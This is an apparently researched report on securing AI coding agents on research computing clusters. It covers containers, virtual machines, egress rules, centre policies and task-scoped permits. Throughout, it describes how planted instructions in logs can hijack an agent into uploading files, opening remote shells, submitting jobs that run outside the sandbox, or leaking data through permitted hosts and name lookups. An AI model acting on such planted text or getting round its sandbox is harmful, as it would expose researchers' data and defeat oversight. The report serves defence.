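The restricted container gives the agent the least access but also prevents much useful work. The agent can analyse a log and correct a script, but cannot download a missing package or test the correction in a new job. A researcher could install the software beforehand and submit the job personally. That is reasonable for one failed simulation, but would become tedious if fifty failed.

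A virtual machine protects files on the host better than it protects the network. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent administrator rights inside a replaceable Ubuntu virtual machine and leaves internet access on. A firewall inside the virtual machine blocks private network addresses, but the agent can use its administrator rights to turn it off. Limits that must hold even if the agent is hijacked therefore have to be set on the host.

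Settings vary between sites and versions, so Aalto recommends testing what the sandbox blocks. Before starting the agent, a researcher can open a shell inside the sandbox and try to list the SSH directory, create an empty file in the project's storage, fetch a web page and query the job queue. If any of these attempts unexpectedly succeeds, the table's entry for that set-up does not apply.

### Jobs and remote commands

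A sandbox restricts the agent's commands and the processes they start, but a job the agent submits through Slurm is not one of those processes. The `sbatch` command sends a request to Slurm and exits, and a Slurm service on a compute node later starts the job. The job descends from that service, so it should inherit none of the sandbox's limits. This is an inference from how the programs work, but it agrees with *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, which points out that a submitted command runs with the user's full credentials on every node it uses.

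Suppose an agent in workspace-write mode writes a job script that deletes old results from the group's storage. The sandbox would block the deletion if the agent ran the script directly, but the script would succeed if submitted as a job. Codex's default network setting gives some protection, because `sbatch` normally has to contact the scheduler over the network, and the agent must ask for permission to do that. But a researcher who turns on network access so the agent can install a package may also allow it to submit jobs, probably without intending to.

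The most direct remedy is to sandbox the job too. The job script can start a container on the compute node with the same limited mounts. The agent must not be able to edit the code that starts the container, so that code belongs in a submission wrapper outside the working directory. The agent would supply only the program and the resource request, and must have no other way to submit jobs.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* recommends that, when important decisions depend on a job's results, the job run under an account the agent cannot use. It also describes a launch gate that reads each submission command and the script behind it, and blocks anything it cannot fully interpret. In a test with planted instructions, the gate blocked all 24 launches the instructions ordered and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. The paper comes from the company that develops the gate. The gate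 does not check a job's input files, so an approved program could still compute the wrong thing.

Commands sent over SSH run outside the sandbox in much the same way, because a service on the remote machine starts them. A sandbox on a laptop therefore does not limit what the agent does on the cluster. The researcher can withhold SSH access from the sandbox or, as NERSC recommends, run the harness on the remote machine so that its sandbox applies there.

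Nagashima's system can also send long builds over SSH to virtual machines on other computers. Anyone who controls the main machine can then control these workers too, so Nagashima advises using them all for a single project. He also recommends network rules that stop the workers from opening connections back to the main machine.

Other programs that take requests can create the same gap. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that sandboxing works only if it covers every relevant effect of the agent's actions. It gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that runs tools in a restricted environment when it calls them directly but not when it calls them through an MCP server. A notebook kernel that the researcher started earlier can also create this gap. Even without such a program, the agent can leave a harmful change in a script that the researcher later runs outside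 the sandbox, so its edits still need review.

### Missing features and the Codex fault

Purdue RCAC reports that the sandboxes built into Codex, Claude Code and Gemini's command-line tool are often unavailable on shared login nodes. One reason may be that some administrators turn off unprivileged user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users create isolated environments. They do this because the feature gives those users access to more of the kernel, which may contain flaws. According to OpenAI's documentation, if bubblewrap is not installed, Codex uses a bundled substitute that needs this feature.

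On a laptop, the researcher can install bubblewrap and change the system's security settings, but on a cluster only the staff can change those settings. Codex shows a warning at start-up when bubblewrap is missing or the substitute cannot create the namespace it needs. The warning is easy to overlook, particularly when an editor starts the agent.

Sandlock works without namespaces or administrator rights, but it requires Linux 6.12 or later, and clusters often keep older kernels for years. It does not run on older kernels, which is better than silently applying weaker limits but leaves the researcher without a sandbox.

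Where no sandbox works, Purdue tells users to rely mainly on permission rules and approval prompts, to direct writable work to scratch space, and to block `rm -rf` and `sudo`, which requests administrator rights. These measures are useful, but a rule that blocks `rm -rf` does not stop a Python script from deleting the same files. If a task needs only a few files, it may be safer to copy them to a laptop and run the agent in a sandbox there.

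A working sandbox may also conflict with the cluster's storage. NERSC warns that recent versions of Codex have a fault in how the built-in sandbox interacts with the centre's filesystems. It has reported the fault to OpenAI and recommends version 0.155.1, which predates the fault. NERSC's guide still carried the warning in late October 2026 and gave no cause or date for a fix.

MinIO's *OpenAI Codex / Agents SDK* describes a similar conflict with the company's own storage product, which presents remote data as an ordinary folder. The folder disappears when Codex's sandbox rebuilds the directory layout, so MinIO tells users to turn the sandbox off and run Codex with full access. MinIO's example runs in a container, which still provides a boundary, but a researcher who copied the setting on a login node would have none.

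NERSC's solution is better because it keeps the sandbox, but users of an old version miss later security fixes, including any to the sandbox itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) records a sandbox fault in much earlier versions of Codex that could let the agent write outside the project folder. Researchers at NERSC should therefore treat version 0.155.1 as temporary and check the centre's guide before updating.

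### Virtual machines on a researcher's computer

Virtual machines are easier to use on a laptop or workstation than on a cluster, where users may not have access to the hardware features they need. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) starts a small Linux virtual machine on a Mac and shares the current folder with it, so the agent can work on the project but cannot see the rest of the disk. The agent can still change or delete anything in that folder.

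SideKernel keeps Claude's login outside the virtual machine, where a broker adds it to requests. A switch blocks all outgoing traffic except the connection to Anthropic's model service. When it is on, planted instructions could not make the agent upload files to an attacker's website, though Anthropic would still receive whatever the agent read.

Prasakis compared the features of five products using 23 tests of tasks such as sharing files, opening network ports and keeping installed packages after a restart. He did not measure speed, memory use or startup time. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a commercial product, each passed 19 tests, and the other three each passed 12. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, so SideKernel's high score is weak evidence that other people would find it easier to use. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

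In Prasakis's survey, 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents currently ran them in an isolated environment, seven had stopped and 35 had never done so. A third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, and Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower in general. Among the 33 with experience of isolation, eight had trouble setting up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with networking and seven with sharing files. Only four complained that it was slow. Of the 35 who had never isolated an agent, 21 had never considered it, so inconvenience is not the only reason people go without.

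Nagashima cites two studies of the speed of KVM, the virtualisation system built into Linux. In one, the Linux kernel compiled in a virtual machine at 95.9% of the speed on the physical machine, which would add about two and a half minutes to an hour's work. The other found a 6% overhead on a set of parallel computing benchmarks. Neither study tested Nagashima's system, and the results may not carry over to a Mac. They also do not cover GPU work, for which Nagashima's system makes no provision.

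A virtual machine needs its own memory, disk space and software updates. Nagashima says his small research team found this manageable in four projects, but he has not yet measured the effort. He recommends at least one machine per project, which would keep an agent working on one project away from another's files. After a suspected attack, the researcher can delete the machine and start again, but must also revoke any tokens stored on it.

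To fix the failed simulation, the researcher could copy the job script and error log into a virtual machine, let the agent propose a correction, review the changes, and submit the new job themselves. This works well when the files the agent needs are small. If it has to examine terabytes of output, a restricted container on the cluster is more practical because the agent can read the data in place.

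## Network rules

Network rules determine where a hijacked agent can send the data that file rules let it read. Egress is traffic that leaves a machine or site. Agents usually need some egress to contact a model hosted elsewhere, so sites have to choose which connections to leave open.

### What an outgoing connection allows

If planted text in the failed simulation's log hijacks the agent and the network is open, the agent can download and run a program the attacker wrote, or upload the researcher's files and keys to the attacker's server. It can also open a remote shell, a connection through which the attacker types commands on the cluster and reads the results. A firewall that blocks incoming connections generally does not stop a remote shell, because the cluster starts the connection.

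In IBM's two penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues gained remote shells on both products, and neither product restricted outgoing connections. The GitHub assistant ran on models the company hosted itself, but this did not prevent the attack.

Blocking egress limits the harm from a successful hijack. The agent can still delete files or waste computing time, but the attacker can't easily collect data or take direct control. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that strict egress rules forced the company's own red team, which attacks agents to find their weaknesses, to work entirely through the agent. The testers had to steer it, get past filters on its output and restart it when it began refusing requests, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

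The testers could often still extract passwords and tokens because the agent revealed them in chat. An outsider who plants text in a job log isn't chatting with the agent, so they would need it to write the secrets somewhere they can read, such as a public comment or a loosely protected shared folder. NVIDIA gives no figures for either result.

Incoming connections need a separate rule. As with notebook servers, any service the agent starts on a login node should accept only local connections and require a login.

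### From no network to unrestricted access

Network rules differ mainly in how much of a connection they check.

| Rule | What it checks | What remains possible | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, because every connection fails | Damage to local files, and disclosure to the model if the harness runs outside the block | No downloads or installations during the session |
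| List of permitted addresses | The destination's numeric address and port | Any use of a permitted machine, including other sites at the same address | Entries stop working when a site changes its address |
| List of permitted names | The domain name | Uploads to any permitted site that accepts them | Someone has to add each new site |
| Filtering proxy | The name and, if it can decrypt the traffic, the type of request, the account and the content | Data disguised as, or included in, an ordinary request | Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read every token |
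| Unrestricted access | Nothing | Downloading hostile code, sending data anywhere, remote shells | None until something goes wrong |

A proxy is a program that makes network connections for other programs. Most proxies for agents check only domain names. Anthropic has warned that Claude Code's filter did not inspect traffic, and that permitting a broad site such as GitHub could let data out. Docker gives the same warning about its own sandboxes. Both companies add that an attacker may get around a name filter by domain fronting, which disguises a request to a blocked site as one to a permitted site that shares its infrastructure.

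Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* claims that with the company's sandbox "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". That is true only if no permitted site can be used to send data out.

Restricting the types of request an agent can make helps somewhat. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a bug report whose instructions lead an agent to send the project's latest commit message to an outside server. Codex's cloud version can refuse requests that upload or change data, which would block this one. The agent could still leak text by putting it in the address of a download request.

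*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex's read-only mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy cannot inspect traffic inside an encrypted tunnel to determine whether an operation only reads.

Name lookups can also leak data. Before connecting to a site, a program gets the site's numeric address from a name server. An attacker who runs the name server for a domain can receive data hidden in the names the agent looks up, even if the firewall blocks the connection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting lookups to trusted name servers. A trusted server that forwards every query would still pass the data on, so it should preferably look up only permitted names.

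### Settings that are easy to misread

In Codex, network access for commands and the proxy that restricts it are separate settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access, and turning on the proxy alone changes nothing. With both on, commands can reach only the outside sites that the user has listed. A researcher who turns on network access to install one package but forgets the proxy also gives every later command unrestricted access.

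The proxy also blocks local and private addresses by default. Clusters commonly use private addresses for internal services such as the scheduler, so the proxy would probably prevent the agent's commands from submitting jobs.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, the list of permitted domains applies to shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, the list does not apply to the built-in tool for fetching web pages, to MCP servers running on the same machine or to hooks. Claude may ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the rerun proceeds without a prompt if an existing rule allows the command. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Users can turn off the reruns and make Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable.

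Running the whole harness in a container with one network rule avoids most of these exceptions. Jobs still need a separate rule on the compute node. Under NIST's zone design, compute nodes have no direct route to the internet, although sites may differ.

### A policy for a genomics project

For example, an agent might write and debug analysis code on a cluster for a project that compares patients' tumour genomes with public reference sequences. It needs to connect to a hosted model, the site's package mirror and one public sequence archive, and the network policy blocks and logs all other connections.

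| Destination | Why the project needs it | Rule | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The agent cannot choose an action without it | One host, open only to the harness, using the project's account | Anything the agent reads, including patient data |
| Package mirror | The analysis needs standard tools | The site's mirror, download requests only | Text hidden in the names of requested packages |
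| Public sequence archive | The comparison needs reference genomes | The download host, read-only requests, no login | Text or sequence data included in a request's address |

The rule for the model service restricts connections by account as well as by host. Many customers use the same host, so a rule that checks only the hostname would let a hijacked agent send files there under an attacker's account. Codex contacts the model from outside the sandbox, so the commands it runs don't need access to that host. If the harness and its commands share one container, a proxy can add the project's key to each request and reject requests that carry any other key.

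With the mirror, agents don't need access to the public registries. If the mirror forwards requests for unknown packages to a public registry, the registry's operator sees the requested names, which could carry a little hidden data. A mirror that holds only approved packages prevents this. A malicious package could still arrive through the mirror, but it would have trouble sending stolen keys to an attacker.

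Archives that publish sequences generally accept deposits too, so the policy permits only the download host and gives the agent no login. The agent could still easily leak data by accident. If the download host also offers sequence search, the agent may submit part of a patient's genome to identify an unfamiliar fragment. The archive's operators would then receive it, which could breach the project's data agreement, although an attacker would probably never see it.

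The policy omits GitHub, which will annoy people because so much research software is hosted there. NVIDIA similarly recommends blocking installations from arbitrary web addresses and code repositories by default. A researcher who needs a particular repository can download it before the session and give the agent a copy.

Ready-made lists are much broader. According to OpenAI, the preset for common software dependencies in Codex's cloud version includes GitHub, Google and Microsoft's Azure. Outsiders can hold accounts on all three. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, warns in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that researchers have demonstrated ways to get data out through this preset that still work. A hand-written list of three hosts takes more effort to set up but gives an attacker far fewer places to collect data.

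### Protected data in a permitted request

The largest gap in the network policy is the connection to the hosted model, which the agent needs in order to work. The agent has to send the model what it reads, so if it opens a patient's file, the next request may contain the patient's data. That request goes to a permitted host, under the right account, with normal encryption.

Li notes that network auditing and data-loss prevention (software that looks for confidential material leaving a site) can miss data disclosed through such a request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could search it for patient numbers or long runs of DNA letters, but it could miss data that the agent had summarised or reformatted, and a strict filter would also block harmless reference sequences. A limit on traffic volume might stop someone from sending whole genomes, but a table of diagnoses may take up only a few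 kilobytes.

An agent can disclose sensitive data to its model provider without any attacker being involved. For example, an agent asked why a script fails on one patient's file will probably open the file. Aalto Scientific Computing therefore warns that isolating an agent does not make sensitive data safe to send to a model provider.

A permitted site that accepts uploads is worse than the model provider in one respect, because an attacker may be able to read what is uploaded there. The provider is at least a known company with a contract and a retention policy. A research group may reasonably accept sending it ordinary unpublished code, but the data agreement for patient data may prohibit sharing that data with the provider, whatever the provider promises.

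### Local models, gateways and synthetic data

If a site runs the model on its own machines, the harness needs only an internal address to reach it, and the network policy no longer has to allow connections to an external model service.

The main cost of running a model locally is hardware. Keeping a model on one node with eight GPUs for the 26 days of the Harvard study would have taken 4,992 GPU-hours, or about 0.7% of the total that Zheng and colleagues recorded. A large centre could spare that, though one node might not serve all its users, and a small laboratory may have no node to spare. The site also has to maintain the service, and it usually has to use an open-weight model, which planted text can divert more easily. With a local model, the agent's commands still need egress rules, as IBM's test of the GitHub assistant shows.

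A site gateway receives requests from researchers' harnesses and passes them to models the site has chosen. Aalto Scientific Computing documents one for the university and is also testing a set-up in which agents such as Codex use models in Microsoft's European data centres. A gateway can check who sent each request, use the site's contract instead of personal accounts, and send requests from confidential projects only to a local model. Firewall rules are also simpler because harnesses need to reach only one destination.

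An outside company still receives the contents of any request the gateway forwards to it. Staff have to run the gateway and add new models, and every agent on site may stop when the gateway fails. If it logs full requests, the log becomes a large store of confidential material. For most universities, a gateway still seems a better use of limited staff time than separate arrangements for each research group, provided that protected data don't pass through it to outside models.

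The third approach is to keep protected data where the agent cannot read them. Aalto Scientific Computing recommends giving agents only public data or synthetic data (artificial records in the same format as the real ones). In the genomics project, the agent could develop the analysis on synthetic patient records. The researcher would then run the finished code on the real files under another account.

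Giving the agent only synthetic files, and no real patient data, offers the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on a filter or a provider's promises, but it slows debugging. Synthetic files may lack the unusual entry that makes the real analysis crash. The real error message may quote that entry, so the researcher has to remove any patient details before showing the message to the agent. This is manageable for an occasional failure but becomes a burden when the data are messy and the code is new.

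### Blocking by default

NVIDIA considers egress control mandatory for agents. Its red team advises blocking network connections from sandboxed programs unless the user approves them, with a narrow list of permitted sites to reduce the number of prompts. An organisation should also keep a list of forbidden sites that users can't override. Each approval should cover a single action, because an attacker could exploit a saved approval later. *Securing Agentic Workflows*, published by Dartmouth College in May 2026, relays this advice to developers and calls default blocking non-negotiable.

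Research clusters present a difficulty. Zheng and colleagues argue that complete isolation is impractical because agents often need the network to fetch data.

NVIDIA allows exceptions, and Zheng and colleagues do not defend unrestricted access, so they disagree about how many exceptions science needs. Packages and code come mostly from a handful of sites, so a short list of allowed sites could cover a large share of the fetching at Harvard, but data may come from a different archive for each project. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many separate destinations each user contacted, and a site would need that figure to estimate the burden of default blocking.

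Dividing the work into two stages makes it easier to restrict an agent's network access. In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI, setup scripts install software with the network on, and the agent then works with the network off by default. Secrets configured for the environment are available only during setup. A research group could do the same by downloading its packages and public data in an environment with no confidential files, then starting the agent with the downloads mounted as read-only.

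The two-stage approach suits a planned analysis better than an exploratory one, in which the agent may find halfway through that it needs another dataset. The researcher then has to approve a new site or fetch the data personally. This extra work seems justified when the agent can read confidential files or powerful credentials. For an agent working only on public data in an account with nothing to steal, a longer list of approved sites is reasonable.

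An agent can search the web while its commands remain offline, as Codex does. By default, Codex's search tool uses an index kept by OpenAI instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to text that an attacker has just planted, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. With an OpenAI model, the search terms go to a company that already receives the conversation.

### Testing the block

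Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that tests meant to be offline had internet access because of a misconfiguration, and reached three real organisations. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A researcher can check a much simpler set-up in a few minutes. A harmless request from inside the agent's environment to an unlisted site should fail, whether it uses the site's name or its numeric address. If the policy restricts lookups, looking up an unlisted name should fail too. A download from the archive should succeed, but an empty test upload to a server the group controls should fail. Running the same checks in a short test job shows whether the compute node has different rules.

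A test of the network rules has to run the same way the agent's commands run. In Claude Code, a command the user types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands and to decline any offer to retry them unsandboxed. The built-in web tool and any MCP servers need separate checks, because a blocked shell command doesn't show whether their connections are blocked too.

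## What computing centres allow

Researchers can limit an agent's file and network access themselves, but the centre that runs a cluster decides whether they may use one there. Centres' written policies in 2026 differ widely. Some centres supply settings and tools to help agents work well, and at least one bars AI tools that contact an outside company.

### Six policies

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits agents from acting repeatedly until they reach a goal unless a human approves each action. One of its examples is an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and repeats, which is how an agent would normally fix a failed simulation. Arizona's shorter version of the policy, *Agentic AI*, permits an agent to run commands that the user has reviewed and approved.

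Arizona does not accept safeguards written only in prompts or agent instructions as human oversight. That is sensible, since a model may not follow them. But the human approval Arizona requires is also weak protection when people approve nearly every request.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, bars from its cluster any AI tool that sends prompts, data or metadata to external servers, even through usage statistics or automatic update checks. Calling a public AI service from the cluster requires a formally approved, documented exception. Researchers may run models stored on the cluster, with outbound network access turned off. A harness connected to such a model could still break the rule by checking for updates.

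Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* allows agents on the Palmetto cluster only inside a Slurm allocation on a compute node. NERSC accepts agents as "user-directed development assistants" for authorised project work. LUMI allows them but forbids users from giving LUMI credentials to an agent on a third-party system. Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* describes the centre's position as "proactive engagement, not prohibition".

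| Centre | May an agent run? | On which nodes? | Unattended? | With an outside model? | Who answers for its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Yes, if the user approves its commands | Compute nodes for heavy work | No | No specific rule | The user |
| Fred Hutch | Only with local or approved internal models | No specific rule | No specific rule, but AI should not submit or manage jobs | No, without an approved exception | Not stated for agents |
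| Clemson University | Yes | Compute nodes only | Limited tasks, such as summarising logs | Yes, if the data rules permit it | Not stated for agents |
| NERSC | Yes, under the user's direction | Login nodes for light work | Only in an isolated environment | Yes, but not with prohibited data | The user |
| LUMI | Yes | No specific rule | Discouraged | Yes, but not with sensitive data | The user |
| Purdue RCAC | Yes | Login nodes for light work | Not for submitting jobs | Yes, with approved systems for regulated data | The user |

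These rules may change quickly. The Clemson row reflects the April 2026 version, and the Fred Hutch, NERSC and LUMI rows reflect June versions. LUMI warns that it may impose stricter rules if they are needed to keep the system stable.

Centres disagree most about unattended work. At Harvard, the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* recommends running long unattended tasks as batch jobs, with limits on the agent. For these runs it suggests a Claude Code mode that refuses any action that would need approval, so the agent can only read files and do what the user's rules allow. Such a run would violate Arizona's policy. On shared systems, NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* prohibits modes that run commands without asking.

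Purdue RCAC suggests giving an agent more freedom in research work, such as writing analysis code, where mistakes usually do little harm and show up quickly. It advises users to review every command in operations work, such as deleting data or cancelling jobs. The distinction is useful, but a wrong scientific result can go unnoticed for much longer than Purdue's examples of code that fails to compile or a plot that looks wrong.

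Centres also differ on subagents, which are agents that another agent directs. Arizona prohibits agents from creating and directing them autonomously. NERSC thinks they are useful for narrow tasks and can make work easier to audit.

LUMI's credential rule depends on who controls the machine that runs the harness. Researchers may run an agent on LUMI or on their own workstation, even if the workstation holds their SSH keys. They may not give an online chatbot or cloud-based editor access, because LUMI's terms of use prohibit credential sharing. LUMI applies this ban to any agent on "a system that you do not control". The rule keeps keys off third-party machines, but it does not prevent prompt injection, because an agent on the researcher's workstation can still read text planted by an attacker.

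### Why the rules differ

Fred Hutch gives its reason as "to reduce security and compliance risk". Its rules refer repeatedly to protected and restricted data, and a cancer centre presumably holds a lot of both. The University of Utah sets stricter rules where data is sensitive. According to its *Coding Agents*, it allows approved outside agents in its general computing environment but none in its protected one, where it rules out Claude "because of data leakage".

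The University of Arizona's *Acceptable Use* bars researchers from storing or analysing controlled data, such as health records or export-controlled material, on the university's HPC systems. Sensitive data therefore do not explain the university's ban on autonomous workflows.

Contracts and law impose further limits. Clemson tells researchers to check sponsor, ethics board and export control rules before giving data to an AI tool. It allows confidential data to go only to services that it has approved and that are protected by a contract. Harvard's research computing centre, FASRC, does not allow personal AI accounts for work on its cluster, whereas Utah lets researchers use a personal Claude subscription in its general environment.

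Limits on data can make a permissive policy much stricter in practice. According to the Kempner Institute, researchers at Harvard may use cloud-based agents only with public data, unless their school has a suitable contract with the provider. The institute also says that most unpublished research code and results do not count as public. A researcher whose account is not covered by such a contract therefore could not use a cloud-based agent on most current work.

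Other rules address the load that agents put on login nodes. CWRU (Case Western Reserve University) calls agents "no longer appropriate" there because they may degrade the nodes' performance and stability. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Agent*, attribute the load to long-running processes that communicate with the model and operate the cluster. FASRC asks its users to limit the number of agents on its login nodes, while the Kempner Institute, whose users log in through the same nodes, prohibits agents there.

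Moving an agent to a compute node protects the login node's processors and memory, but the agent still uses the same scheduler and shared filesystem. Zheng and colleagues found that agents on Harvard's cluster ran about 7.9 times as many directory-tree searches per user as people did. Such searches can slow storage for everyone. Clemson prohibits rapid loops of Slurm commands, and NCAR tells users not to let agents search from the top of shared filesystems.

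Moving agents to compute nodes also has drawbacks. Clemson's example session reserves four processor cores for two hours, or eight core-hours, even if the agent spends most of that time waiting for the model. With four cores, an agent that ran for 7.5 days, the median age of agent processes at Harvard, would reserve 720 core-hours. An agent that uses a hosted model would also need a compute node with internet access, which some sites deliberately do not provide. Aalto Scientific Computing instead gives coding tools their own login server, which keeps most of their load away from other users without charging a project for idle time.

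Xie and colleagues propose keeping the agent off the cluster. In their system, Diamond Agent, a separate service monitors the jobs and wakes the agent only when there is a result or a problem. In two tests, the remote work took 37 and 84 minutes, and the model made no status checks during that time. This design would reduce the load on the cluster, but Arizona would probably still prohibit the agent from choosing and submitting the next job without approval.

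Staff capacity probably affects what these centres can offer, though none of them gives it as a reason for its rules. Purdue writes context files and MCP servers for its users' agents, and USC maintains its own harness settings. LUMI and Aalto do not support third-party agents. Utah hosts an open-weight model on test hardware and is waiting for permanent equipment before offering the service for protected data. For a small centre, writing a ban takes less work than building any of this, though enforcing the ban may take at least as much.

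### The dispute over bans

Zheng and colleagues argue that banning agents would sacrifice their benefits and be "difficult to enforce", because agents use the same shell, filesystem and scheduler as people. They also oppose treating agents as ordinary users, since the extra load and risks would grow as more people adopted agents. They want centres to design interfaces and policies specifically for agents.

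Arizona justifies its ban by citing the risk that agents will "take actions that are difficult to observe or reconstruct". The Harvard study supports this concern, since it found that agents leave little record of why they changed something. But a ban does not improve those records, and if some researchers ignore it and hide their agents, staff may find the agents' actions even harder to trace.

Arizona bans only unsupervised agents, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. But this narrower rule is probably harder to enforce than a complete ban. A centre could trace processes to find a prohibited harness on its login nodes, as the Harvard study did, but process records would not show whether a person had approved each command.

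Arizona allows staff to stop activity that looks like an autonomous or poorly supervised agent, even before they know what the user intended. This makes its rule workable, but staff could also stop legitimate work, such as a conventional script that resubmits failed jobs and might look much like an agent. Purdue does not ban agents, but it also reserves the right to stop disruptive ones without notice.

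Fred Hutch's rule is easier to enforce because a firewall can block connections to model providers whether or not anyone is supervising the agent. But the firewall would not stop an agent harness on a laptop from reading cluster files over SSH and sending them to a model from there.

In *Hello Computer*, Lentner (2026) presents Purdue's case for engagement. His working hypothesis is that agents are "mostly harmless" if the centre gives them accurate information about the cluster. He argues that they speed up familiar errors without making them larger, and that existing controls limit the damage. For instance, quotas and limits on job counts restrict how much of an allocation an agent can waste.

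This argument is stronger for wasted computing time than for deleted files. Lentner lists confirmation prompts and root squash as protections against deletion. Root squash is a storage setting that stops an administrator on one machine from having administrator rights over shared files. It does not stop an agent from deleting files that its own user may delete, so only the prompt protects those files. An agent's speed can also increase the damage, because it may delete more files or submit more jobs before anyone notices.

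Neither Arizona nor Purdue has published incident rates from before and after its policy, so there is no direct evidence about which approach prevents more harm. Purdue's approach seems reasonable for a centre that already has quotas, backups and staff to maintain agent settings. Arizona's caution makes more sense where those protections are weak.

### What user responsibility settles

Arizona, NERSC, LUMI and Purdue all hold users responsible for what their agents do. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for an agent's actions "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". NERSC explicitly holds users responsible for their agents' data access, software installation and outside network activity. FASRC also holds them responsible for any breach of a data use agreement, the contract that sets the conditions for using a dataset.

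Under this rule, staff know whom to contact, which project to charge and whose access to suspend, and users cannot avoid a penalty by blaming the model. The rule also gives researchers a reason to set up a sandbox or choose narrower credentials before starting an agent.

Holding users responsible does much less to prevent harm that they could not reasonably foresee. If planted text made an agent send another project's data to a model provider, as in Li's example, FASRC's rule would make the researcher responsible for the breach, although someone else wrote the instructions. Penalising the researcher would not recover the data or deter the attacker. Data use agreements are usually contracts between institutions, so the university may still have to answer to the data's owner.

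LUMI does not back up its supercomputer filesystems, so if an agent deletes a colleague's only copy of a dataset, identifying who was responsible will not recover it. Limiting the agent's write access beforehand would be more useful.

Responsibility is less clear when the centre's own instructions contribute to the error. Suppose one of Purdue's context files gives the wrong storage path and an agent overwrites data there. Purdue's wording makes the user accountable, even though staff wrote the instruction the agent followed. Purdue asks users to report bad advice, and NERSC says it does not guarantee that its guidance is correct or secure, but neither policy covers how the centre would share responsibility for such a mistake.

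Users may also be unable to explain an incident. Arizona expects them to help investigate because agents' actions can be hard to reconstruct, but a researcher who broke the rules by leaving an agent running overnight may know less about what it did than the logs record. Aalto asks researchers to tell staff which agents they use and how, and offers to check the logs with anyone who suspects a problem. Users may be more willing to report a mistake early if they expect help and not just a penalty.

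## Limiting an agent to its assigned task

Centres hold researchers responsible for what their agents do, but a cluster normally has no record of what a researcher asked an agent to do. A hijacked authorized agent is one that planted text has diverted from its task, although its account permits every action it takes. Li compares what existing controls verify with what staff would need to know to recognise such an agent. The table applies this comparison to an agent debugging a failed job in project A.

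| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login checks | Who the user is | Whether the user or a planted line prompted a command |
| File permissions | Which files the account may open | Whether debugging this job requires them |
| Job accounting and quotas | How much computing time the account used | Whether the user wanted those jobs |
| Separation between users | That users' processes, files and traffic stay apart | Whether the agent has strayed within its own user's session |
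| File and network monitoring | Which data moved over the channels it covers | Whether a normal request to the model carried project B's data |
| Agent action logs | Which actions the agent chose | Whether it was following the request or the planted text |

Li points out that staff cannot reconstruct the task after an incident unless the agent or its harness recorded the task and linked it to later actions. Li therefore proposes task-scoped authority, which separates the resources a task needs from everything the user's account can reach.

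### A permit for one failed job

A task permit could set those limits in writing before the agent starts. If the failed simulation used 8 GPUs for up to 24 hours, a permit for debugging it might look like this.

| Field | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Readable paths | Read project A's code, the job's inputs and logs, and the installed software |
| Writable paths | Write to one new directory that holds copies of the job script and analysis code |
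| Scheduler actions | View the failed job's record, submit test jobs of up to one hour on two GPUs, and cancel only those test jobs |
| GPU-hour cap | Use 8 GPU-hours in total |
| Destinations | Contact the model service through the group's account, and download from the site's package mirror |
| Expiry | Work until 6 p.m. today, when any remaining test jobs also stop |

The permit's cap of 8 GPU-hours covers four full-length test jobs. Repeating the whole simulation could take 192 GPU-hours, so the researcher would submit that job personally. If planted text contained instructions to read project B or resubmit jobs all night, the permit would block access to project B and limit the jobs to 8 GPU-hours. It would not stop the agent from sending project A's unpublished inputs to the model or making a bad change to the copied script, because the task requires access to the inputs and the script.

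In *ASCEND*, Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) propose a similar "action contract". Their example contract specifies the operation, project directory, site and resources, and limits the agent to two retries and eight GPU-hours. It has no fields for network destinations or expiry.

A task may also turn out to need access that the permit doesn't include. The simulation might read a table of material properties from project B, and the job might have failed because someone changed the table's format. The agent cannot read the table, so it should stop and ask the researcher, who could then add read access to that one file until 6 p.m. Granting access to all of project B would avoid a second request but remove most of the protection.

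An attacker could also write in the log that the answer is in one of project B's files. The researcher should therefore look for evidence that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a line in the original job script that loads the file. If the only evidence is the log, the researcher can check the file without using the agent.

### A separate identity for the agent

To enforce a permit, the cluster has to distinguish the agent from its user. On Harvard's cluster, the two share an account, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer from process ancestry which one was acting. They argue that clusters should treat agents as principals, meaning identities to which a system can grant rights directly.

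The site could issue the agent an identity when the researcher starts the task and link it to both the researcher and the permit. The filesystem and scheduler would then allow only what both the researcher's account and the permit allow, and their logs would record the agent as well as the user. The identity would expire with the permit. Any job the agent submitted would have to carry the same identity, or it would run with the researcher's full rights.

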